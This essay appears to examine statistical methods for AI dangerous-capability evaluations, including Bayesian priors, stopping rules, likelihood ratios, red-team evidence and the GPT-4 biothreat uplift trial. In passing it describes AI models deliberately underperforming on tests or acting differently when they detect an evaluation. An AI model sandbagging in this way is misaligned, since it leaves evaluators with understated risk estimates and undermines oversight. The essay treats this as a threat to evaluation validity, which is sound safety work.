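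Later work supports the approach for agents in particular. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML in 2026, compared it with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort changed a quarter as much as the bootstrap estimates. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially for agents, and that a beta-binomial model fits them markedly better.

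Pooling results across similar attacks can hide a single dangerous ability. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at one attack, while its failures at similar attacks give a Beta(1, 49) prior, with a mean of 2%. The estimate for the first attack drops from 30% to under 7%. This is reasonable if the three successes were luck, but if the agent is unusually good at that attack, the lower estimate seriously understates the danger.

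The strength of the pooling depends partly on the prior for the spread. In the first HiBayES trial, this prior, which Luettgau and colleagues describe as mildly informative, puts about 95% of its probability on a σ below 0.2. Near a success rate of 50%, that means areas typically differ by five percentage points or less. The actual gap was 37 points. With 8,000 answers the prior did little harm, but with ten attempts per area it could have pulled the two estimates close together. Supporters of explicit priors can fairly reply that readers can spot this problem only because the prior was published.

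Another weakness is that HiBayES declares two models equivalent when one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. If one model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and another in one of two, the 95% intervals with uniform priors are about 40% to 60% and 9% to 91%. The rule would therefore declare the models equivalent even though the second had made only two attempts. An equivalence test with a smallest effect of interest, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for uplift trials, would not declare equivalence from so little data.

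Researchers have already used hierarchical models to study dangerous capabilities. For their biology trial, Hong and colleagues fitted four Bayesian models. Two treated the five laboratory tasks separately and two pooled them, and one of each pair also allowed for differences in participants' skill. They tested how well each model predicted results left out of the fitting, and on that basis chose the pooled model that included participant skill. The 77.8% probability that AI access helped comes from that model, so it depends on the assumption that an effect on one task is evidence about the others.

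### Stopping when the answer is clear

In a fixed-threshold test, a developer who adds runs after a disappointing result invalidates the test's stated error rate. With an explicit prior, the posterior is the same whether or not the developer planned the extra runs, because it depends only on the prior and the likelihood, and neither changes with the reason for stopping. Statisticians call this the stopping rule principle. For example, if the agent succeeds once in 93 runs, a uniform prior gives a 95.2% probability that its success rate is below 5%, whether the developer planned 93 runs from the start or planned 59 and then added more.

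Critics reply that a developer could exploit the Bayesian rule. If an agent's true rate is exactly 5% and the developer keeps testing until the posterior probability of a lower rate reaches 95%, chance fluctuations will eventually produce that result, though it may take an enormous number of runs. Defenders of the rule answer that such agents will be a small minority of those that reach 95%, provided that the prior matches the mix of agents developers submit. Under that condition, the Bayesian rule limits the share of passing agents that are dangerous, whereas Wald's sequential test limits how often a given dangerous agent passes and doesn't depend on a prior.

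In practice, Bayesian stopping is attractive mainly because tests need fewer attempts. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes AISI's program optstop, which ends a test once the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width (five percentage points by default) or once further attempts barely narrow it. Pilditch ran about 2,000 attempts for each of nine combinations of score type and performance level, then worked out where the program would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

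Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because a short series of failures gives a narrow interval near zero. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be narrower than one percentage point. For a single success rate with a uniform prior, this raises the number of runs without a success needed to stop from about 70 to about 350. The main experiment didn't trigger this safeguard, because its lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

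The program guarantees only that its intervals are narrow. In simulations, its 94% intervals for pass-or-fail scores contained the true value only about 80% of the time, and never did when the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%. The intervals miss 0% because the statistical model does not allow a rate of exactly zero, so they always start slightly above it. This matters less to a regulator, who mainly cares whether the upper end is high enough. The shortfall at ordinary rates is more serious for a safety claim, because some of those intervals will lie entirely below the true rate.

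Evaluators can also save runs by choosing the most informative prompts. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep a beta distribution for each prompt and update it after every response. They use these distributions to calculate how many prompts have a success rate above a chosen level, and how uncertain that count is. They then run the prompt they expect to reduce the uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, this took 43–44% fewer runs than dividing them evenly among the prompts.

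It gave little advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them and no prompt was much more informative than another. Models would also fail almost every task in many dangerous-capability tests, so evaluators should not count on the larger savings. Kher and colleagues also treat prompts as independent, which can lead to the same strange result as the 100 separate uniform priors when a test has few attempts per prompt.

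### From a test score to a risk

Even with an exact success rate, an official would not know how much harm to expect. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) complain that AI companies use cyber thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs, counting a model as risky above the line and safe below it. They instead propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which quantities affect the probabilities of others.

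The smallest useful network has two nodes. The first is whether the agent is over the capability threshold. After the 50 failures, the worried evaluator gives this a probability of 12%. The second is whether a serious attack occurs within a year. Suppose experts put its probability at 8% if attackers have an agent over the threshold and at 2% if they don't. The overall probability of an attack is then

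0.12 × 8% + 0.88 × 2% ≈ 2.7%

With the uniform prior it would be about 2.4%, so the choice of prior for the test hardly matters here. If the experts had said 20% instead of 8%, the worried evaluator's result would be 4.2%. Varying the inputs to see which matter most is called sensitivity analysis, and Jackson and colleagues count it among the main benefits of a network. One can also reason backwards from an outcome. If a serious attack occurred, the probability that the agent is over the threshold would rise from 12% to about 35%.

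Jackson and colleagues sketch a larger network for AI-assisted phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. Its nodes include how convincing the messages are, who the attackers are, how often defences detect the messages and how fast defenders adapt. Evidence for some nodes comes from test scores, and for others from incident reports and expert opinion. To combine these sources, the modeller treats each expert's estimate as if it came from a chosen number of observations, as with the beta prior. For example, if an expert expects a 10% success rate and the estimate is given the weight of 20 attempts, the modeller starts with Beta(2, 18) and adds real test results to those counts.

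Jackson and colleagues use the phishing network as an illustration and do not calculate a risk from it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds Bayesian networks around MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and uses scores on two cyber benchmarks to estimate how much AI increases the risk. Both human experts and language models supplied estimates for the study.

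Checking such models against reality is difficult. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data exist on when AI cyber risk becomes intolerable, that experts often disagree about how severe the threats are, and that industry reports may exaggerate dangers to sell products. They suggest checking whether a network's results agree with other measures, such as red-team results, and whether it would have predicted later incidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes the stricter test of publishing predicted effects for cyber uplift studies before the studies take place. It also warns that if poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance by the AI model lowers the test scores, the error would affect every part of a network and make all the risk estimates based on those scores too low.

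### What the small-sample evidence supports

Advocates of Bayesian methods often cite their accuracy in small tests, where common alternatives can fail. The textbook confidence interval is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. If an agent fails all 50 attempts, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the developer had proved that the agent can never succeed. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, gives the same interval because resampling 50 failures produces only more failures.

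Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true success rates at random and simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then measured each kind of interval's coverage, or how often it contained the true rate. At 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals had a coverage of 92.5%, and in smaller tests it was lower still. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior had close to the right coverage at every size.

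The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and uses no prior, did the same. It contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. The standard error is calculated from the candidate rate, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no successes. For the invented agent, the Wilson interval extends up to 7.1% and the Bayesian one to 7.0%, a difference too small for a regulator to notice.

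*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also warns against the bootstrap, after extensive simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items. Its software, evalstats, chooses intervals by their performance in simulation and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Some of the chosen intervals are technically Bayesian, but the overall approach is still frequentist, meaning it judges methods by their error rates over repeated use.

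These studies show that evaluators should abandon the textbook interval for small tests, but they are much weaker evidence for stating one's beliefs as a prior. Coverage is a frequentist standard, and in the simplest case a method with no prior meets it as well as a Bayesian one. Bowyer and colleagues also drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, which guarantees good average coverage for the Bayesian intervals. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones, but the textbook intervals are a weak standard for comparison. Bowyer and colleagues chose a uniform prior to keep their expectations about a model out of the result, and they caution that a subjective prior can introduce bias.

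The evidence is stronger for hierarchical models. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size. They knew of no readily available frequentist alternative. The simulated data again came from the same kind of model as the analysis. But real evaluations often have groups of related tasks, and ignoring the groups makes the results look more certain than they are.

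### Whose prior?

The most common objection to explicit-prior reporting is that the prior has to be somebody's. One answer is to use a reference prior, a standard choice meant to add as little information as possible. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both reference priors, yet after 50 failures their posteriors fall on opposite sides of the 95% bar. The difference is large because the data contain no successes, as is common in dangerous-capability tests. Statisticians also disagree about what "no information" means. A prior that is uniform over success rates is not uniform over the odds of success, and before the test it puts a 95% probability on a rate of 5% or more. The optstop default for a group of tasks, centred on a success rate of 50%, puts even less probability on a rate below 5% for the typical task. A regulator could adopt one such prior for everyone, but the posterior would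 then reflect a convention and might not match what any informed person believes about the agent.

Expert elicitation tries to find out what informed people believe. Jackson and colleagues mention three established procedures. Cooke's method tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well. In SHELF, a facilitator helps a group agree on one probability distribution. In IDEA, experts estimate privately, discuss their reasons and estimate again before someone averages the results. Such exercises are feasible for AI, and experts made forecasts before Hong and colleagues' trial. But there are few known answers for testing experts' judgment about unprecedented dangers, and averaging the estimates of two opposed camps may produce a view that nobody holds. A developer may also be tempted to choose experts whose views suit it.

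An expert's confidence can matter even more than the estimate. Beta(20, 200) has the same 9% mean as the worried prior, Beta(2, 20), but is equivalent to evidence from ten times as many attempts. After the 50 failures, the probability that the agent's rate is below 5% is only 5% under Beta(20, 200), compared with 88% under Beta(2, 20). The two experts would give the same best guess, so a procedure that elicits only best guesses would miss their disagreement.

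The third answer is to report the posterior under several priors, as in the table above. For the 50 failures, the summary would be that the probability of a rate below 5% is between 88% and 98%, depending on the prior. This range is more informative than any single figure, and it shows the official that the test was too small to settle the matter for people who start with different priors. The official still cannot tell from it whether a 95% requirement has been met.

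More testing narrows the range. After 72 clean runs, all three priors give at least a 95% probability. Under Beta(20, 200), the agent would need more than 300 clean runs to reach that level, so the length of the test still depends on whether anyone is willing to rule out that prior.

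## The case for reporting evidence and leaving the prior to the reader

If a developer reports likelihood ratios, nobody has to settle on a prior before the report is published. For the 50 failures, the developer would tell the regulator that the result is about eight times as probable at a true success rate of 1% as at 5%, and readers would multiply their own prior odds of 1% against 5% by that factor.

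The figure comes from the chance of 50 failures at each rate:

likelihood ratio = P(data, if the rate is 1%) / P(data, if the rate is 5%) = 0.99⁵⁰ / 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 / 0.077 ≈ 7.9

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that this ratio measures how strongly the data support one hypothesis over the other. *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013) quotes this principle, the "law of likelihood", and credits the statistician Richard Royall with the case for using it to measure evidence. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) explains that Royall's approach separates evidence from both personal belief and a test's error rates.

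Suppose three readers of the developer's report agree that the rate is either 5% or 1%, but start with different odds.

| Starting odds that the rate is 5% | Starting probability of 5% | Probability of 5% after 50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 3% |
| Even | 50% | 11% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 28% |

They still disagree, and if the regulator wants 95% confidence in the lower rate, only the first reader has it. But all three used the same factor of eight, so they disagree only because they held different beliefs before the test.

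The evaluator knows how agents behave in the test, but the regulator may have intelligence about attackers or confidential results from other developers. The evaluator's posterior leaves that information out, and a regulator who wants to add it must first remove the evaluator's prior. If the evaluator reports a likelihood ratio instead, the regulator can apply it directly to their own prior. Ratios from independent tests of the same two hypotheses can also be multiplied, so another 50 failures would raise the combined ratio to about 62 to 1 and lower the most worried reader's probability to about 5%.

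### Misleading evidence

Even a correctly calculated ratio can favour the wrong hypothesis, because a dangerous agent may fail 50 times by luck. If one hypothesis is true, the chance of a ratio of k or more in favour of the other is at most 1/k. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) notes that this limit holds even if the researcher checks the data after every observation. Wald's sequential test gets its guarantee from the same limit. Likelihood-ratio reporting differs from that test only in omitting the fixed threshold of 20 and the verdict.

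For a ratio of eight, the limit is one in eight, and the actual chance for the 50 runs is 7.7%. The paper also gives a much lower figure for large samples, which works out at about 2% for the same ratio. That figure relies on a bell-curve approximation, which can be far too low when successes are rare, as in the invented test.

Zhou and colleagues build their audits on e-values, which generalize this ratio. An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 if the null is true. The invented developer's ratio is an e-value against every rate of 5% or more, because a more capable agent is less likely to produce a long run of failures. The 1/k limit therefore holds for all dangerous agents, including those well above the threshold.

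### How far a clean result can move anyone

An evaluator can also work out in advance how large the ratio could be. Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds under a fixed testing budget. A test has one ceiling for evidence of safety and another for evidence of danger. In a test of 50 attempts, the strongest evidence of safety is no successes, which gives the same factor of eight that the invented developer obtained. A regulator who wanted a factor of 20 could have rejected the plan before the first run. Rescoring or summarizing the same 50 results cannot raise the ceiling, because processing data adds no information about the agent.

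The ceiling drops quickly as the harm becomes rarer. Kaur usually compares some harm rate with half that rate, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, Kaur's figures convert to these ratios:

| Rates compared | No harmful outputs | One harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
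| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

A model with a harm rate of 0.01% has a 95% chance of producing nothing harmful in 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate has a 97% chance. Seeing nothing harmful therefore hardly helps to tell them apart. If p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate as a fraction of it, then for rare harms

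ln(likelihood ratio for the lower rate) ≈ n × p × (1 − r)

A harm ten times rarer thus needs about ten times as many prompts. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean prompts at a rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. Kaur's maximum of 100,000 prompts cannot shift the odds by even a factor of two once the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur points out that the harm rate depends partly on the scoring rule. A judge that also flags borderline outputs records a higher rate, which may bring the test back within a feasible budget. But the clean result would then be about borderline outputs, and the evaluator would need a further argument to connect them with the catastrophic harm.

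The last column of the table leads to what Kaur calls the crossing rate, at which a clean result and a single harmful output carry equal evidence:

crossing rate ≈ ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

For 520 prompts and a halved rate, the crossing rate is about 0.13%. Below that, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result, and above it the clean result is stronger. Kaur uses this to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. The answer is weaker than it sounds, because above about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, a single harmful output also favours the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so one is fewer than expected. At that rate both results are reassuring, and the clean one is more so. A clean result outweighs a harmful output that counts against the model only when the rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

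That single output's strength as evidence also depends on the safer model's rate of harm. As the harm becomes rarer, the output's ratio approaches 1/r, which is 2 to 1 only because Kaur gives the safer model half the rate of the model under test. If the safer model had a tenth of the rate, one harmful output would count nearly 10 to 1 against the model under test.

### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

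Kaur extends the calculation to red-team campaigns by replacing the two harm rates with two elicitation rates. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign draws out the harm if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it registers a harm if the model is acceptable. If n independent campaigns all fail, the evidence for safety is

likelihood ratio = ((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))ⁿ

Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then favours safety by 9 to 1, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts on a benchmark meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the red-teamers used. Such campaigns are one source of the non-benchmark evidence that Kaur wants for very rare harms.

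Now suppose that a second campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. Its attack success rate against unsafe models is as high as the first campaign's, but one failure favours safety by only 1.5 to 1. Even five failures (7.6 to 1) are weaker evidence than a single failure of the first campaign. If both rates were 90%, a failure would provide no evidence. Evaluators commonly report the attack success rate, but Kaur argues that readers cannot tell from this rate alone how strongly a failed attack favours safety. The percentages are illustrative, as Kaur did not measure them on any real red-teaming method.

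To measure q₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Running the same procedure on that model shows how often the procedure detects the capability when it is present. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the two Astra models are close to a positive control. Their successes make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative than if no model had ever got in.

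A small control experiment leaves q₁ very uncertain. If a campaign succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts on the control, the exact 95% confidence interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to 99.7%. With q₀ at 10%, the ratio from one failed campaign could be between 2 to 1 and about 350 to 1, although the best single estimate is 9 to 1. The control may also differ from the model under test. If the model under test performs below its ability when it detects signs of an evaluation, q₁ from the control will be too high for it, and the failed campaign will be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

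Estimating q₀ is harder still, because it requires models that everyone accepts as safe. An evaluator who cannot measure q₀ can use an upper limit, which is cautious because it makes the calculated evidence for safety weaker.

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, for a developer to complete for each model and category of harm. The invented developer could fill in the main ones like this:

| Field | Entry |
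|---|---|
| Harm category | The dangerous task, with the threat it represents |
| Elicitation procedure | Automated attempts with a stated set of tools |
| Trial unit and counts | One fresh agent run; 50 runs, 0 successes |
| 95% upper confidence bound | 5.8% |
| Success rate if dangerous (q₁) | 5%, from the policy; no positive control |
| Success rate if acceptable (q₀) | 1%, by assumption |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 to 1 for the lower rate |
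| Strongest claim the test supports | Odds shift towards safety by at least a factor of two |

The missing control is the weak point, because without one the regulator cannot tell whether any agent could have succeeded with those tools. The full template also includes the test's power and the standard of evidence, which Kaur derives from the prior odds and the relative severity of the two possible mistakes. Users of all three conventions could therefore work from the template. Few developers publish even the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of harmful results and trials.

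### Forensic practice

Forensic scientists have reported likelihood ratios for years, because an examiner may know a lot about glass or DNA but should not decide whether the defendant is guilty. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the institute has used this approach in all its work since 2010. The title refers to the *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) from ENFSI, a network of nearly sixty European laboratories. In North America, guidelines from SWGDAM (2025), a working group on DNA analysis, cover likelihood ratios for DNA evidence.

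ENFSI requires examiners to evaluate their findings against at least one pair of competing propositions, usually the prosecution's account and the defence's. If nobody can formulate an alternative, the examiner must say in the report that they have not assessed the value of the findings. By that standard, a developer could not call 50 failed attempts "evidence of safety" without stating which dangerous success rate they are evidence against.

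Examiners may also translate the ratio into words. On ENFSI's illustrative scale, a ratio from 2 to 10 is "weak support", and support becomes "strong" only at 1,000. Harold Jeffreys set the level for strong evidence at a ratio of 10, so he would have called the invented developer's result nearly strong. ENFSI therefore asks examiners to indicate the size of the ratio as well as any verbal label.

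The Forensic Science Regulator's *Guidance* (2026) for England and Wales bases the precision of a reported ratio on the quality of the data. With good data, examiners give two significant figures for ratios of 10 or more and one for smaller ratios. With limited data they give only an order of magnitude, and if they are relying on experience alone they use words. The developer with 50 pass-or-fail results could report "8", while the evaluator with ten control runs should report only a broad range. The regulator also expects examiners to warn their clients if the ratio would be close to 1 whatever they found. AI evaluators can use Kaur's ceiling to make the same check before a test.

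### Sceptics, enthusiasts and the prior it would take

A reader who receives only a ratio must still combine it with a prior, and the evaluator can help by showing the conclusions that different priors produce. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) recommended this for medicine. It proposed keeping the data in a results section and putting any priors in a separate interpretation section, which would show the conclusions that a whole "community" of readers would reach.

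Two members of that community, the sceptic and the enthusiast, have standard definitions. The sceptic's prior centres on no benefit and allows only a small chance, such as 5%, that the treatment works as well as the trial's designers hoped. The enthusiast's prior is equally wide but centres on the hoped-for benefit, with the same small chance that the treatment does no good. Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied both to a British trial of misonidazole, a drug given alongside radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. Because the drug could cause nerve damage, clinicians wanted it to raise the two-year rate of tumour control from 25% to 40%. Given the data up to September 1981, the probability of a benefit that large was 0.1% for the sceptic and 1.6% for the enthusiast. The trial's organizers stopped it at that point without using Bayesian methods, and the later analysis supports their decision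 because even the enthusiast would have thought the hoped-for benefit very unlikely.

Their rule is that evidence of an effect should convince the sceptic, and evidence of little or no effect should convince the enthusiast. So a clean result in a dangerous-capability evaluation should convince a reader who expected danger. After the 50 failures, the reader who began at 3 to 1 still gives the higher rate a 28% chance, so the test was too short. The rule uses the worried prior to judge whether the test was long enough, whereas a table of posteriors under several priors leaves the official to decide which row matters.

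Reverse-Bayes analysis starts from the conclusion and works back to the prior it requires. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1950. It only rearranges the usual rule:

prior odds needed = posterior odds wanted / likelihood ratio

A regulator who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is 1% and not 5% needs odds of 19 to 1. Dividing by 7.9 gives starting odds of 2.4 to 1, or about 71%. The developer can therefore report that the 50 failures are enough for anyone who was already at least 71% sure of the lower rate. After 100 failures, 24% would be enough. Officials can then discuss whether such a starting belief is reasonable, given how earlier models performed, without having to name an exact prior.

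Good also applied the method to imaginary results to find out what people believe. Suppose an expert would need to see 112 failures in a row before considering the two rates equally probable. That result has a ratio of about 100, so the expert must have started with odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of danger. Some statisticians object that working backwards lets people choose a prior to suit the conclusion they want. Held and colleagues reply that this need not happen. In the use described here, the report states the required prior openly, and anyone who defends that prior has to justify it with outside evidence.

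Held and colleagues illustrate this with the RECOVERY trial, in which steroids reduced the odds of death among patients in hospital with COVID-19 by about 41%. They calculate that a sceptic could still reject the result, but only with outside evidence that a reduction of more than about 16% was unlikely. A smaller trial, REMAP-CAP, found no significant effect. A believer in steroids could still count it as credible support, given outside evidence for a reduction anywhere between 0% and 85%. The range is wide because the trial was small and provided only weak evidence. The same reasoning applies to small uplift trials with null results.

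### Which two hypotheses?

The most serious objection to likelihood-ratio reporting is that the ratio depends on which two hypotheses the evaluator compares. The same 50 failures give very different figures:

| Dangerous rate | Safe rate | Ratio in favour of the safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 117 |
| 5% | 0% | 13 |
| 5% | 1% | 8 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 4% | 1.7 |

A developer who chose the rates after the test could make the evidence for safety look almost worthless or fairly strong. ENFSI faces the same problem. It requires examiners to choose propositions for their relevance to the case, not to maximize the ratio, and says they should normally do so before the examination. In one of its examples, a suspect is accused of kicking in a double-glazed window. The examiner expects to find many fragments from both panes on the suspect's clothes but finds only two, both matching one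 pane. ENFSI considers it misleading to then ask only whether those two fragments came from that pane, because the lack of other glass counts in the suspect's favour.

This discipline transfers only partly to AI. In a criminal case the two sides usually supply the propositions, whereas a developer testing its own model may choose both. In the invented case, the policy sets the dangerous rate at 5%, but nothing requires the safe rate to be 1%. A regulator could set the safe rate in advance, or the evaluator could publish the likelihood for every possible rate so that readers could compare any two. But when the attempts are simple and independent, anyone can calculate those likelihoods from "0 successes in 50", so the ratio is convenient but adds no information. The ratio is more informative in a red-team campaign, where readers need the results from control models to work out how much evidence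 a failure provides.

The policy covers every rate of 5% or more, which creates a further difficulty. The law of likelihood compares exact values and, as Royall acknowledged, does not cover ranges. To get a single ratio for a range, someone has to decide how probable each rate within it is. For example, if dangerous agents are equally likely to have rates of 5% and 20%, the ratio in favour of 1% rises from 8 to about 16. The reported ratio can therefore depend on a prior, even though the convention was meant to leave priors to the reader.

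Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that Bayes' rule tells people how to update on their own likelihood ratio, and gives them no reason to adopt a forensic expert's. They accept that experts may report one, but want it accompanied by the range of ratios that other reasonable assumptions would give. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, answer that Lund and Iyer misunderstand the whole approach. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects personal probabilities and treats the ratio as an estimate of a true value, to be reported with its margin of error. For AI evaluations, the demand for a range is sound whichever side is right about the philosophy. An evaluator who reported only "9 to 1" from ten control runs, when the data allow anything from 2 to 350, would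 hide how uncertain the ratio is, which the regulator needs to know.

For a clean result, the developer can use a rate of 5% for the dangerous side and report the ratio in favour of safety as a minimum, because spreading belief over higher rates can only increase it. The safe side has no such shortcut, because a rate of 4.9% is below the threshold but almost indistinguishable from 5%. If every rate from 0% to 5% is equally probable on the safe side, the minimum is about 4.7 to 1. Readers who expect most safe agents to be only just below the threshold would need a lower figure.

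## Whether readers draw the same conclusion from the same result

A regulator can check every figure in a report and still misunderstand what the figures mean. Two studies of AI and biology published enough data for outsiders to recalculate some of the results, yet readers of each have drawn conflicting conclusions from the same numbers.

### GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes a trial that tested whether GPT-4, then the company's leading model, helped people find the information they would need to make a biological weapon. Of the 100 participants, half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone, and the other half GPT-4 as well. The experts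 with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing.

Participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Specialists who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also compared how long the tasks took and how difficult participants found them. Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. Among students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points.

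OpenAI tested every measure separately for each task and cohort, for a total of 50 comparisons, and applied a Bonferroni correction. Correcting for all 50 would lower the significance level from 5% to 0.1%. No difference was significant after the correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed nothing else.

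News coverage made at least two different claims from this result. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, reported a small effect. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reported that GPT-4 was no more risky than online search, which means no effect. OpenAI's wording is partly to blame, because "at most" implies an upper limit and a non-significant test does not set one. OpenAI could have supported the phrase only with an equivalence test, after naming the largest uplift that would count as mild.

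Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought the same results should worry people. He objected mainly to the correction, which guards against researchers trying many unrelated tests and reporting whichever one succeeds. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and Marcus argued that the company should have answered it with one test on total accuracy. OpenAI acknowledged in the footnote that this test would have been significant.

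Marcus is right that the correction was a poor way to answer that question. It would suit a claim about a particular task, such as "GPT-4 helps with formulation". But the choice of a single test is less obvious than Marcus suggests, because OpenAI had five measures and two cohorts and could have called any of ten totals its main result. A reader who relies on the footnote has to trust that OpenAI would have picked total accuracy before seeing the scores.

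Another of Marcus's arguments is weaker. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, the level it had chosen for increased concern, and among the experts the GPT-4 group did better on all five tasks. Marcus points out that the chance of five coin tosses all coming up heads is only 1 in 32. This treats the tasks as independent, but the same 50 experts did all of them. If the GPT-4 group happened to include the stronger biologists, it would have tended to lead on every task.

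Marcus also objected that nobody can prove a null hypothesis with 25 people in each group, that a cut-off of 8 is arbitrary, and that real attackers could work in teams for far longer than the experiment's five hours. OpenAI does not seem to have replied in public, but it had already conceded much of this in its report. It acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects, that standard tests are designed to prevent false alarms when a missed danger may do far more harm, and that nobody knows how much extra access to information would be dangerous. It had an unusual reason for keeping the trial small, since every participant learns something about making biological threats.

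Walsh (2024), reviewing the dispute for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the study was not conclusive and suggested looking at why people failed as well as how many did. The scoring hid some of the reasons, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so an almost complete plan could score about the same as a hopeless one.

### Four experts against one

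Marcus's most alarming figure comes from the formulation task. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with one of the 25 without it, so Marcus described experts as four times more likely to succeed with a language model.

The one-sided exact test for two groups asks how often chance alone would produce so uneven a split. If five successes fell at random among 50 experts, four or more would land in the GPT-4 group with probability

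[C(25, 4) × C(25, 1) + C(25, 5)] / C(50, 5) ≈ 0.17

OpenAI used Barnard's test for these comparisons. It is often more sensitive in small samples, and here it gives a p-value of about 0.12. Either way, the result is not significant at the 5% level, even without a correction.

This allows OpenAI to say only that it found no significant difference on the task. With one success in the control group, the GPT-4 group would have needed six for a significant result at the 5% level, and eleven at the 0.1% level required by a correction for 50 comparisons. GPT-4 could therefore have raised the share of high-scoring experts from 4% to 40% without the difference being significant after the correction.

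A Bayesian analysis could start with a uniform prior on each group's success rate. The posteriors would then be Beta(5, 22) with GPT-4 and Beta(2, 25) without it. The probability that the success rate is higher with GPT-4 would rise from 50% before the data to about 90%, and the probability that it is at least twice as high would rise from 25% to about 65%.

OpenAI could then have reported that GPT-4 probably helps experts with this task, but not that a fourfold effect was established. The 90% also depends on analyzing this task in isolation. Marcus singled it out from ten combinations of task and cohort, and the most striking of ten small results is usually partly due to luck. A hierarchical model of all the tasks would probably give a ratio below four.

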